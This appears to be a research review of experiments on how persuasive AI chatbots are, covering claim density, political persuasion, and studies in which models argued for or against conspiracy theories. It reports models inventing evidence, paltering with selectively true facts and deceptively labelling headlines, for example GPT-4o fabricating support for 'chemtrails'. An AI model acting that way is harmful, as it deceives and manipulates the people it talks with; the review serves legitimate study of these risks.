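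The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, prompt and training. The effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. The models made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims across the study, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. The reader therefore got six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, and about 15 accurate claims instead of five.

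None of this shows that the models were indifferent to truth. The checker compared their claims with web sources, not with the models' own estimates of what was true, so an inaccurate claim could be an honest error, a lie or bullshit.

### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Even if the most persuasive chatbots also make the most false claims, the false claims may not be what makes them persuasive. The Levers study tested this by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary fact-heavy prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points and lowered the persuasive effect by 0.7 points, a drop that could easily be chance.

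This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, or one more in every forty claims. Even if false claims were far more persuasive than true ones, the effect of such a small change would be very hard to detect.

A better test used all the conditions at once, with a regression of the form

attitude change = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

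Here b is the change associated with one more accurate claim, and c is the extra change when the additional claim is inaccurate. Suppose two conversations each contain ten claims, with one inaccurate claim in the first and four in the second. The second should persuade better if c is positive, and equally well if c is zero. None of the three experiments gave a significantly positive c.

The study gives no reason to think that falsehoods are especially persuasive. David Rand, who worked on it, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". AISI suggests that making many claims leads to inaccuracy because a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker material.

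If c were zero, a false claim would persuade as well as a true one, so false claims could still do harm.

### Champion debaters against a slowed-down model

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who had strong reasons to win. Each reader discussed one of ten British policy positions by text and was not told whether they were talking to a person or a model. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all used the fact-heavy strategy.

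The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the positions, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered a top prize of £1,000. The other persuaders were ordinary online workers, professional canvassers, and the best performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people.

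| Persuader | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the reader, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which wasn't significant.

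The models had an obvious advantage in output. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. In one condition, the researchers therefore delayed the models' replies by an average of 92 seconds and held their messages to the debaters' length. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the team set a new target each day:

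target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned data already collected. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first half of the data, its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words.

With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Readers also rated the slowed-down models nearly 12 points lower on a 100-point scale for the strength of their arguments and for how much they taught. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by a little over half as much.

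Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the AI's lead to claim density. Across 13 groups of conversations, claim density, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. It was also more strongly associated with persuasion than word count was when the researchers included both in the same analysis.

The debaters' figures fit this account less well. Their 54% increase amounted to only 1.6 extra claims, so even after coaching they made four or five per conversation. The slowed-down models made about 12 and persuaded no better. If only the number of claims mattered, the models should still have been clearly more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose better arguments, or responded more directly to what the reader had just written. The slower pace also gave readers more time to think of objections, so the experiment shows that speed and length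 together produced the models' lead, but not that the number of claims was the reason.

In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 also outperformed human canvassers at getting people to donate money. The model and canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

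### False claims that readers didn't notice

After each conversation, readers rated how far the persuader had "lied or made things up". This rating had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate, so readers who were given a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more suspicious.

Readers who encountered more inaccurate claims didn't feel less well informed. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with readers feeling they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion. These results go further than the Levers regression, which found no advantage for false claims but didn't rule out a disadvantage.

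Frankfurt's bullshitter picks statements to suit his purpose, whether or not they are true. In these conversations, false claims seem to have persuaded readers about as well as true ones, so readers' reactions gave the persuader little incentive to check whether a claim was true.

The low correlation has other possible causes. Automated accuracy scores contain errors, which push any correlation towards zero. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because automated scores agreed closely with professional fact-checkers in the Levers study. Some readers may also have accused their partner of lying because they disliked the argument. The readers were also answering messages in a chat window, with no particular reason to look anything up. People who had been warned about false claims, or paid to find them, might have done better.

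### Voters in three countries

The Levers study measured agreement with policies, whereas *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could change people's preferences between candidates. Before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Similar experiments took place before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The standard prompt instructed the model to be respectful and "fact-based", which was a stricter requirement of accuracy than the models in the Levers study had.

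Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the American effect at around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates. Voters who started out opposed moved further. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, and that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved up to 10 points. The share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a pro-Harris conversation, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai cite research estimating that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

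In Canada and Poland, the researchers also told some models to avoid facts and evidence. The share of people intending to vote for Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, rose by 7.2 points when models argued for him with facts and by 2.5 points when they argued without them. Because the researchers assigned the two strategies at random, this difference supports the idea that facts persuade. But the strategies did not differ reliably in their effect on voting intentions for Mark Carney, Poilievre's Liberal opponent, or for either candidate in Poland. A yes-or-no voting intention is a fairly crude measure, so it could have missed smaller differences.

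The models' claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries the models that argued for the right-leaning candidate were less accurate. Under the standard prompt, average accuracy scores differed by about 22 points out of 100 in the United States, 6 in Poland and 2 in Canada. To check whether this was specific to the American chatbot, the researchers had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the participants. These models were also less accurate when arguing for Trump.

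Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what models "know". A model trained on text with more false claims in favour of one candidate would probably repeat more false claims for that candidate. The accuracy gap between sides depends on the case, however. In a further experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two sides. Three pairs of candidates are too few to support a general rule about left and right.

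The checker might have been politically biased, so Lin and colleagues showed 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, whose average rating leaned towards agreement in every case. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because people who have just read a verdict and its reasons may be inclined to accept them.

A low score also didn't always mean that a statement was false. The checker gave 20 out of 100 to a passage about Trump's support for school choice, partly because it left out the criticism that such policies divert money from public schools. It gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, calling the passage subjective and heavily biased. These scores mix falsehood with one-sidedness. But a checker that ignored one-sidedness would miss misleading omissions. Rand points out in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) that a model can mislead by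 omission while making only accurate claims. That would be paltering if the model selected its claims to create a false impression.

Two of Lin's results complicate the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. In the Canadian experiment, models that avoided facts were nearly 5 points less accurate than those that used them, whereas in the Levers study, asking models for many facts made them less accurate. A model that needs a few facts for a short message can probably pick accurate ones, and its accuracy may fall only when it has to produce dozens. In the American experiment, accuracy rose by more than 5 points with each successive message. It should have fallen if the models were running out of reliable facts, but three rounds may have been too few for that to happen.

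### Why more claims might persuade better

Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which of three explanations accounts for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular reader finds convincing. Or readers may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, the sort of surface cue that Petty and Cacioppo's theory describes.

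If each claim adds something, readers should be learning from the facts. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) makes this plausible. In the study, giving Republicans a large amount of accurate and balanced information raised their confidence in American elections, which earlier fact-based attempts had failed to do. Because the information was balanced, its effect is harder to attribute to one-sided persuasion, but the study doesn't rule out that the quantity of information itself contributed.

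The second explanation is easy to put in numbers. If each claim has a probability p of being the one that convinces a reader, the chance that a list of n claims contains at least one such claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, 12 claims give a 46% chance of success and 37 claims give 85%. Tripling the number of claims less than doubles the chance of success, which broadly matches the diminishing returns in the experiments. But if persuasion depended on finding the right argument, a model with more information about the reader should have found it sooner. In the Levers study, personalisation added less than a point. Perhaps the details the models received, such as age, party and stated reasons, weren't good guides to what would convince someone.

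The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among readers who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more). This gives the cue explanation some support, because people with little knowledge tend to rely more on surface cues. But they also have more to learn, so the result fits the first explanation too.

A false claim that readers don't recognise could persuade them because it looks like evidence, because it happens to be the argument that convinces them, or because it makes the list longer. Their failure to notice it therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. Adding true claims that have little bearing on the position under discussion could help separate the explanations. These claims should increase persuasion if readers are responding to quantity, and do very little if readers are weighing what each claim supports.

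### How much of the effect lasts

The Levers team contacted some participants again a month after they talked with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained, depending on the set of conversations.

Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the change in candidate preference lasted for more than a month. They estimated this by using each person's immediate change to predict the same person's change at the follow-up. The coefficient was 0.34, so someone who had moved 10 points further than another person straight after the conversation was, on average, 3.4 points further at the follow-up. This association doesn't rely on random assignment. In a comparison of the randomly assigned groups, about 26% of the original difference remained, which was too little to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

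The 2026 study followed people for longer. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same positions again, most of them about ten months after their conversation and some about five. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect on donations was also undetectable when people received another £1 about four and a half months later.

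These results suggest that most of the effect disappears within a month and nearly all of it within a year. The studies used different models, topics and people, so they don't track the decline of a single effect. Still, an effect of nearly 2 points after so long is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

The AI kept an estimated 14% of its persuasive effect, while the human debaters and canvassers kept 5%. This is some evidence that long lists of claims didn't persuade readers mainly as a surface cue. If they had, Petty and Cacioppo's theory suggests that the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans'. But the margins of error are wide enough that the AI's true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%, and the human share could be as high as the AI's.

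### Paid participants and ordinary voters

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation and measured what happened once it had begun. In the 2026 study, the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon doubts that people would engage with chatbots the same way without being paid. He adds that political messages must compete for attention, and that people tend to discount information they disagree with and avoid its sources.

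Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so they may have been more on their guard than someone who asks a chatbot a neutral question and gets a slanted answer. However, most participants heard only one case before giving their second rating, while voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side.

The comparison with human persuaders also has limits. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent AI-written submissions, and persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Campaign staff who can paste in prepared answers would be faster than the debaters. The persuaders were also strangers to their readers, and a friend or a doctor might be more persuasive with far fewer claims.

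These limits affect estimates of how much chatbots could change an election more than they affect the finding about accuracy. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that persuading a voter by chatbot costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The same research found that traditional methods are still easier to use on a large scale. A campaign can deliver a leaflet without the voter's cooperation, but a long conversation requires a voter willing to keep replying.

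## Whether true conclusions have an advantage over false ones

In the political conversations, false claims persuaded readers about as well as true ones. But the models were arguing for policies and candidates, which aren't true or false, so those experiments couldn't show whether true conclusions are easier to argue for than false ones. Any such difference is a truth advantage. If a model lowers belief in a false theory by 12 points when it argues against the theory and raises belief by 8 points when it argues for it, the truth advantage is 4 points.

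There are two main hypotheses about how large an advantage true conclusions have. The first is that people are fairly good at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Since true conclusions usually have more and better evidence behind them, a model should be more persuasive when arguing for a true conclusion than for a false one, even if it is free to lie for the false one. The second is that people can't check claims in the middle of a conversation, so they respond to anything that looks like a fact. If so, true conclusions have no advantage and may be at a disadvantage, because an honest persuader can use only real facts.

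The 2024 experiments on conspiracy theories couldn't distinguish between these hypotheses, because the model argued only against the theories. Costello and colleagues found that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted at least two months. *Science* has since published an expression of concern about the article. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the authors had found inconsistencies in their dataset. Both results hold in the corrected dataset, which covers 2,044 people and which Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* in September 2026. The method also works on beliefs tied to prejudice. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports that belief fell substantially among 1,224 Americans, compared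 with two control groups.

### Arguing for and against the same theories

Costello and colleagues compared AI persuasion for and against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans in total, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. A model then argued either for the theory (bunking) or against it (debunking). An automated fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so debunking nearly always meant arguing for the true conclusion.

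In a simpler design, researchers would try to convince sceptics and dissuade believers, but any difference between the two effects might then come from differences between the two groups. Choosing people who were unsure avoids this problem.

The first three studies used GPT-4o. Study 1 used a version without its usual safeguards, and Study 2 used the standard version. In both, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. Study 3 replaced that permission with a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments.

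| Study | Rise in belief after bunking | Fall in belief after debunking | Truth advantage | False claims when bunking | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2: standard model | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3: truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The truth advantage in the first two studies is too small to distinguish from zero, and the confidence intervals make an advantage of more than about 4 points unlikely in either. GPT-4o's standard safeguards hardly mattered, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the bunking conversations in both studies.

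One participant in Study 2 was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and supplied made-up evidence. By the end, the participant was 99% confident and was writing about the need to stand up to people in power.

Debunking produced more changes of 40 points or more in Study 1, and again produced more large changes in Study 4. This fits the idea that a decisive argument is easier to find for a true conclusion. But part of the difference may come from the scale. A participant who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by more than 35. The average starting belief in Study 1 was 55, so more people probably had room for a 40-point fall than for a 40-point rise.

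### How the truth constraint worked

With the truth constraint, bunking lost almost two-thirds of its effect, while debunking worked about as well as before. Study 3 used a separate sample, about ten years younger on average than the one in Study 2, but age didn't predict how much people's beliefs changed across the experiments as a whole. Within Study 3, where the researchers randomly assigned people to bunking or debunking, debunking was clearly more effective.

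The drop had two causes. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory. It often started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's in Study 2.

The average increase in belief dropped from 11.9 points to 4.6. Weaker arguments and the model's switching sides seem to have contributed more evenly to this drop than Costello and colleagues conclude, since they attribute it mainly to switching sides. By their figures, belief fell by 14.4 points in the 15% of conversations in which the model switched sides. For the overall average to be a 4.6-point increase, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the other 85%. Weaker arguments therefore account for the drop from 11.9 to about 7.8, and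 switching sides accounts for the rest.

Among conversations in which the model would have complied with either instruction, debunking still had an advantage of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 6.1). This is the experiments' closest measure of the advantage a true conclusion has when both sides must stick to accurate claims. The advantage is modest, and the interval nearly includes zero.

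GPT-4o made false claims 22.8% of the time when it was allowed to invent evidence, but 5.9% of the time when it was told to be accurate. Ignorance can't explain most of the false claims in Study 2, because the model could avoid them when told to. It had some representation of which claims were true, and its instructions determined whether that representation affected what it wrote.

### Misleading people with true claims

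A model can raise belief in a false theory without making many false claims. In Study 3, bunking still raised belief by 4.6 points, although about 94% of the claims were not rated "false". In Studies 1 and 2, the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, not much less than the average.

Costello and colleagues think the model was instead paltering, or misleading people with true statements. For example, a model's case that NASA staged the moon landing could include the true statement that the agency seems to have erased its original tapes of the first moonwalk, but omit that good copies of the broadcast survive. A fact-checker who rated each sentence separately would find no errors.

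Costello and colleagues distinguish local truth, the accuracy of each claim, from global truth, the accuracy of the conclusion. Requiring each claim to be accurate ensures only local truth. It helps with global truth because accurate evidence is usually scarcer for a false theory, but a model can still select the few facts that support a false conclusion.

### Newer models and the choice to refuse

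Study 4 tested four newer models with their standard safeguards and the original permission to invent evidence. Three of them mostly followed their instructions.

| Model | Followed the instruction to bunk | Rise after bunking | Fall after debunking | False claims when bunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

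Averaged over these models, the rise was 20.1 points and the fall 20.3, so true conclusions again had no overall advantage. Both changes were larger than GPT-4o's. Claude made about half as many false claims as the other two and was at least as persuasive when bunking, which suggests that the extra falsehoods did little to make Grok and Gemini more persuasive. But this is weak evidence, because the models also differ in style and length.

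When instructed to promote the theory, the fourth model, GPT-5.2, argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

With GPT-5.2, true conclusions had a very large advantage over false ones, but the advantage came from the model rather than from its readers. Readers who talked to Claude or Grok showed no sign of resisting false conclusions. Such an advantage depends on the developer and could disappear with a new version or a different model.

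People also differed in how easily a model could change their beliefs. Costello and colleagues pooled the four studies and estimated the gap in final belief between bunking and debunking. It was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, so trust in AI seems to make people more open to a model's argument whether or not its conclusion is true. Frequent users of AI moved less, and political views made no reliable difference.

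### How people rated the misleading model

In Study 1, people rated the bunking model higher than the debunking model, though we would have expected lower ratings if they could sense that it was misleading them. On average, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking model, and said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after bunking. Study 2 had similar results.

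However, the same paper reports that people rated the debunking model 0.23 standard deviations higher across all the conversations from the four studies in which the model followed its instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the first two studies, which supplied about half of those conversations and in which people rated the bunking model about 0.25 standard deviations higher. For the pooled figure to be right, people in Studies 3 and 4 would have to have rated the debunking model higher by about 0.7 standard deviations. The paper doesn't mention such a reversal, and its discussion repeats that people preferred the bunking model, so the sentence giving the pooled result may have the direction reversed. The separate results for Studies 1 and 2 are safer to rely on, and they show no sign that people noticed they were being misled.

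### What people would post

The truth advantage was much clearer in what people said they would share. Before and after the conversation in Study 4, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to publish it. Five language models scored each post on whether it supported or opposed the theory. Participants who put the likelihood above 50% counted as willing to share their post.

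After debunking, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. After bunking, the share willing to publish a supporting post rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, neither quite statistically significant, and by 4.1 with Gemini. When the model followed its instructions, debunking had about three times as much effect as bunking on what people were willing to post.

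Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about publishing claims that may turn out to be false, because doing so could damage their reputation. The difference between the two sides was just as large among people whose private belief hadn't moved in the model's direction, which supports this explanation. Someone who remains unsure after hearing the case against a theory may still decide it is too risky to post.

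The share of people willing to publish a supporting post may also have had more room to fall than to rise. At least 24% of the debunking group must have been willing at the start, or the share couldn't have fallen so far. The posts were also hypothetical, because the researchers chose for ethical reasons not to ask anyone to publish a conspiracy theory. People may be less careful when they share something in a hurry than when they write a post for a study.

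### Correcting the false beliefs

Everyone in the bunking groups received a correction before leaving. They first read a notice that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it.

In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points during the correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails finished at 10%.

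The correction therefore more than reversed the average effect of bunking, but people still believed the theory more than those who had heard only the case against it. In Study 1, debunking alone lowered belief by 12.1 points, about twice the net fall after bunking and correction. Some of the effect of bunking may have persisted, or correcting particular false claims may be less effective than making a full case against the theory.

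The setting was also unusually favourable for a correction, which came within minutes, addressed each false claim, and followed an admission that the first model had probably misled people. Petrocelli's late warnings about bullshit, which did little to reduce the effect of repetition, were only about the source and didn't identify the false statements. Someone who gets a false answer from a chatbot at home would usually receive neither a warning nor a correction.

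To show that truth itself has an advantage here, researchers would also have to test whether debunked participants hold out when a second model tries hard to convince them of the theory. Nobody tested this. Study 4 did give the debunking group a second conversation, and the effect of debunking survived it, but the model in that conversation corrected false claims instead of defending the theory.

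### Which parts of a debunking conversation matter

If people respond to evidence, a model should be much less persuasive without it. Costello and colleagues tested this in *Just the Facts* with 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory, changing one feature of the standard debunking conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
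| Model told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| No evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed detectably from the standard one. Without evidence, the model still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For example, it asked people who doubted the official account of the 9/11 attacks to think about the victims and the emergency workers. It averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Some of the remaining 3.8-point fall may be regression to the mean.

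The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. Telling people about the AI's aim might therefore reduce the effect by a few points without the experiment detecting it. The results do show that none of the other features is essential. A single message written for the participant also kept an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, though the true share could be from 58% to about 100%.

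The shorter replies contained about a third fewer claims than the standard ones, yet belief fell by at least as much. This doesn't fit easily with the political conversations, where claim density was important. Perhaps a believer has a few particular reasons for holding a theory, so a handful of well-chosen facts accounts for most of the fall in belief. Among people whose belief fell, most said facts and logic had persuaded them, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

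These results only partly support the first hypothesis. They show that people respond to evidence more than to warmth or storytelling, but every version of the conversation argued for the true side. The bunking experiments suggest that people may respond just as much to invented facts.

### Debunking when few facts are available

Most well-known conspiracy theories have been around for years, so models can draw on many existing rebuttals. They have fewer to draw on when a theory is about yesterday's news. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants already believed a conspiracy theory about the event, for example that somebody had staged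 it.

A debunking conversation lowered that belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 points in the Kirk experiment, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. It also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of the known facts did. These effects are smaller than the 13-point effect in the second *Just the Facts* experiment, though the studies used different people and theories.

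Almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman's motives in the days after the attack on Trump, so the model's replies relied less on facts and logic than in conversations about older theories. They focused more on what was still unknown, questions that encouraged reflection, and the need for reliable sources. More information was available in the Kirk experiment, and the replies there were closer to the usual approach.

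So a model can lower belief in an unsupported theory by pointing out the lack of evidence. This seems to give the accurate side an advantage, since "nobody knows yet" is true and can be said immediately. But neither experiment had a model argue for the theories. Such a model might have been just as effective, since it would have had fewer established facts to explain away.

Later surveys had mixed results. Two months after the first attack on Trump, police found another gunman on his property. People who had taken part in the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second incident. The Kirk experiment had no significant effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan, although general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower.

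### Explanations that people can partly check

An experiment on shorter texts suggests that people can judge some parts of an argument better than others, whereas both hypotheses treat them as either able or unable to judge it. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement true or false, and people could revise their answer. Some saw only this label, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, a much older model. The feedback was sometimes deceptive.

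A deceptive label alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who scored well on a test of careful reasoning weren't significantly better protected.

However, explanations were less credible when their logic was faulty, meaning that the reasons wouldn't support the conclusion even if they were true. Readers can notice faulty logic without looking anything up, but they can't tell from the text alone whether a plausible reason is true. People may therefore be able to reject bad arguments, consistent with the first hypothesis, and still accept invented facts, consistent with the second. Fluent model output with valid logic but false premises would pass the only check that most readers can make.

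Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers compared how far ratings moved, regardless of direction. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only 1 point after an honest explanation, but can move down by 3 after a deceptive one. If people began with roughly correct views, deceptive explanations had more room to move their ratings, which would explain the difference without any disadvantage for truth. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

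### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

The same problem affects *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), which compares truthful and deceptive persuasion. Participants took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct ones. While they answered, they chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade them. The study randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. A control group took the quiz alone. A second study used DeepSeek-V3.

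People went along with Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. People who took the quiz alone were already right 70.2% of the time, so the 43-point gap doesn't measure truth's advantage. The change in accuracy is a better measure, and it seems to favour deception. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when truthful and lowered it by 15.1 when deceptive. DeepSeek raised it by 8.3 and lowered it by 17.5.

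Accuracy started at 70.2%, so it could rise by at most 29.8 points but fall by up to 70.2. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made deception look stronger. Dividing each change by the largest possible change in that direction reverses the result.

| Persuader | Gain when truthful | Share of possible gain | Loss when deceptive | Share of possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 7.8 | 26% | 7.8 | 11% |
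| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 | 41% | 15.1 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.3 | 34% | 17.5 | 23% |

On this measure, Claude corrected about four in ten of the answers that would have been wrong and turned about two in ten of those that would have been right into wrong ones. This difference doesn't prove that people recognised better arguments, because those who would have answered correctly often knew the answer, while many of the others were probably guessing, and guessers are easier to persuade. What people already know gives true conclusions an advantage even if they can't judge a new argument at all. It wouldn't protect them on a question they know nothing about, such as the birthday of a little-known researcher.

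Prior knowledge also helped people judge the persuader. When Claude argued for wrong answers, its success rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or some 14 points over the quiz, but it did not fall significantly when Claude argued for right answers. Human persuaders showed no such decline. People who had stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow Claude afterwards (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%). A source that is often wrong can therefore lose influence if people know enough to catch some of its errors, but they have no chance to do this in a single conversation about one unfamiliar theory.

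Claude's advantage over the human persuaders seems to come partly from its confidence. It used more words like "absolutely" and "completely", and persuaders who used more of these were more successful. This analysis is exploratory, and the words may stand in for other features of Claude's style. But a model can use confident wording just as easily when it is wrong, so this is another cue that helps both true and false answers.

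### Where the advantage comes from

The second hypothesis fits the results for average belief better. A model that will invent evidence can move uncertain people towards a false theory about as far as it can move them away from it. If readers try to tell true arguments from false ones during the conversation, they don't do it well enough to affect the average.

True conclusions have some advantages, but mostly not because readers respond to truth itself. When a model's developer or instructions require it to make accurate claims, it has less material to support a false theory. What readers already know also protects them on familiar questions. The advantage in sharing seems to come from people's caution about what they say in public, and it could limit how far a false theory spreads even among people who privately find it more plausible. The advantage in very large belief shifts is the best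 remaining evidence that readers respond to truth itself, but unequal room to move on the scale may explain part of it.

Corrections work well, but they depend on a person or program that knows the first model was wrong. In the experiments, the researchers knew which model had instructions to mislead. When a chatbot makes a careless mistake in an ordinary answer, there may be nobody who knows to correct it.

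## Belief change when the model has no side to argue

When people ask a chatbot a question, usually nobody has told the model to persuade them. Some of the answers are wrong, worded too confidently, or flattering to the user. Such answers come closest to soft bullshit, although experiments on them rarely establish whether the model was indifferent to the truth. In several experiments, the researchers planted the errors or told the model to be agreeable. These experiments can still show how people respond to careless errors, because readers see only the text.

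### Conversational style

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style makes people trust false health information. The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list and got a wrong answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

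Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational style weakens people's assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. But an assistant's ability to detect emotions has no bearing on whether ginger cures cancer. If the explanation is right, conversational style is a surface cue of the kind Petty and Cacioppo described. The experiment measured how credible people found the information, which doesn't show how far their beliefs about cancer treatment moved.

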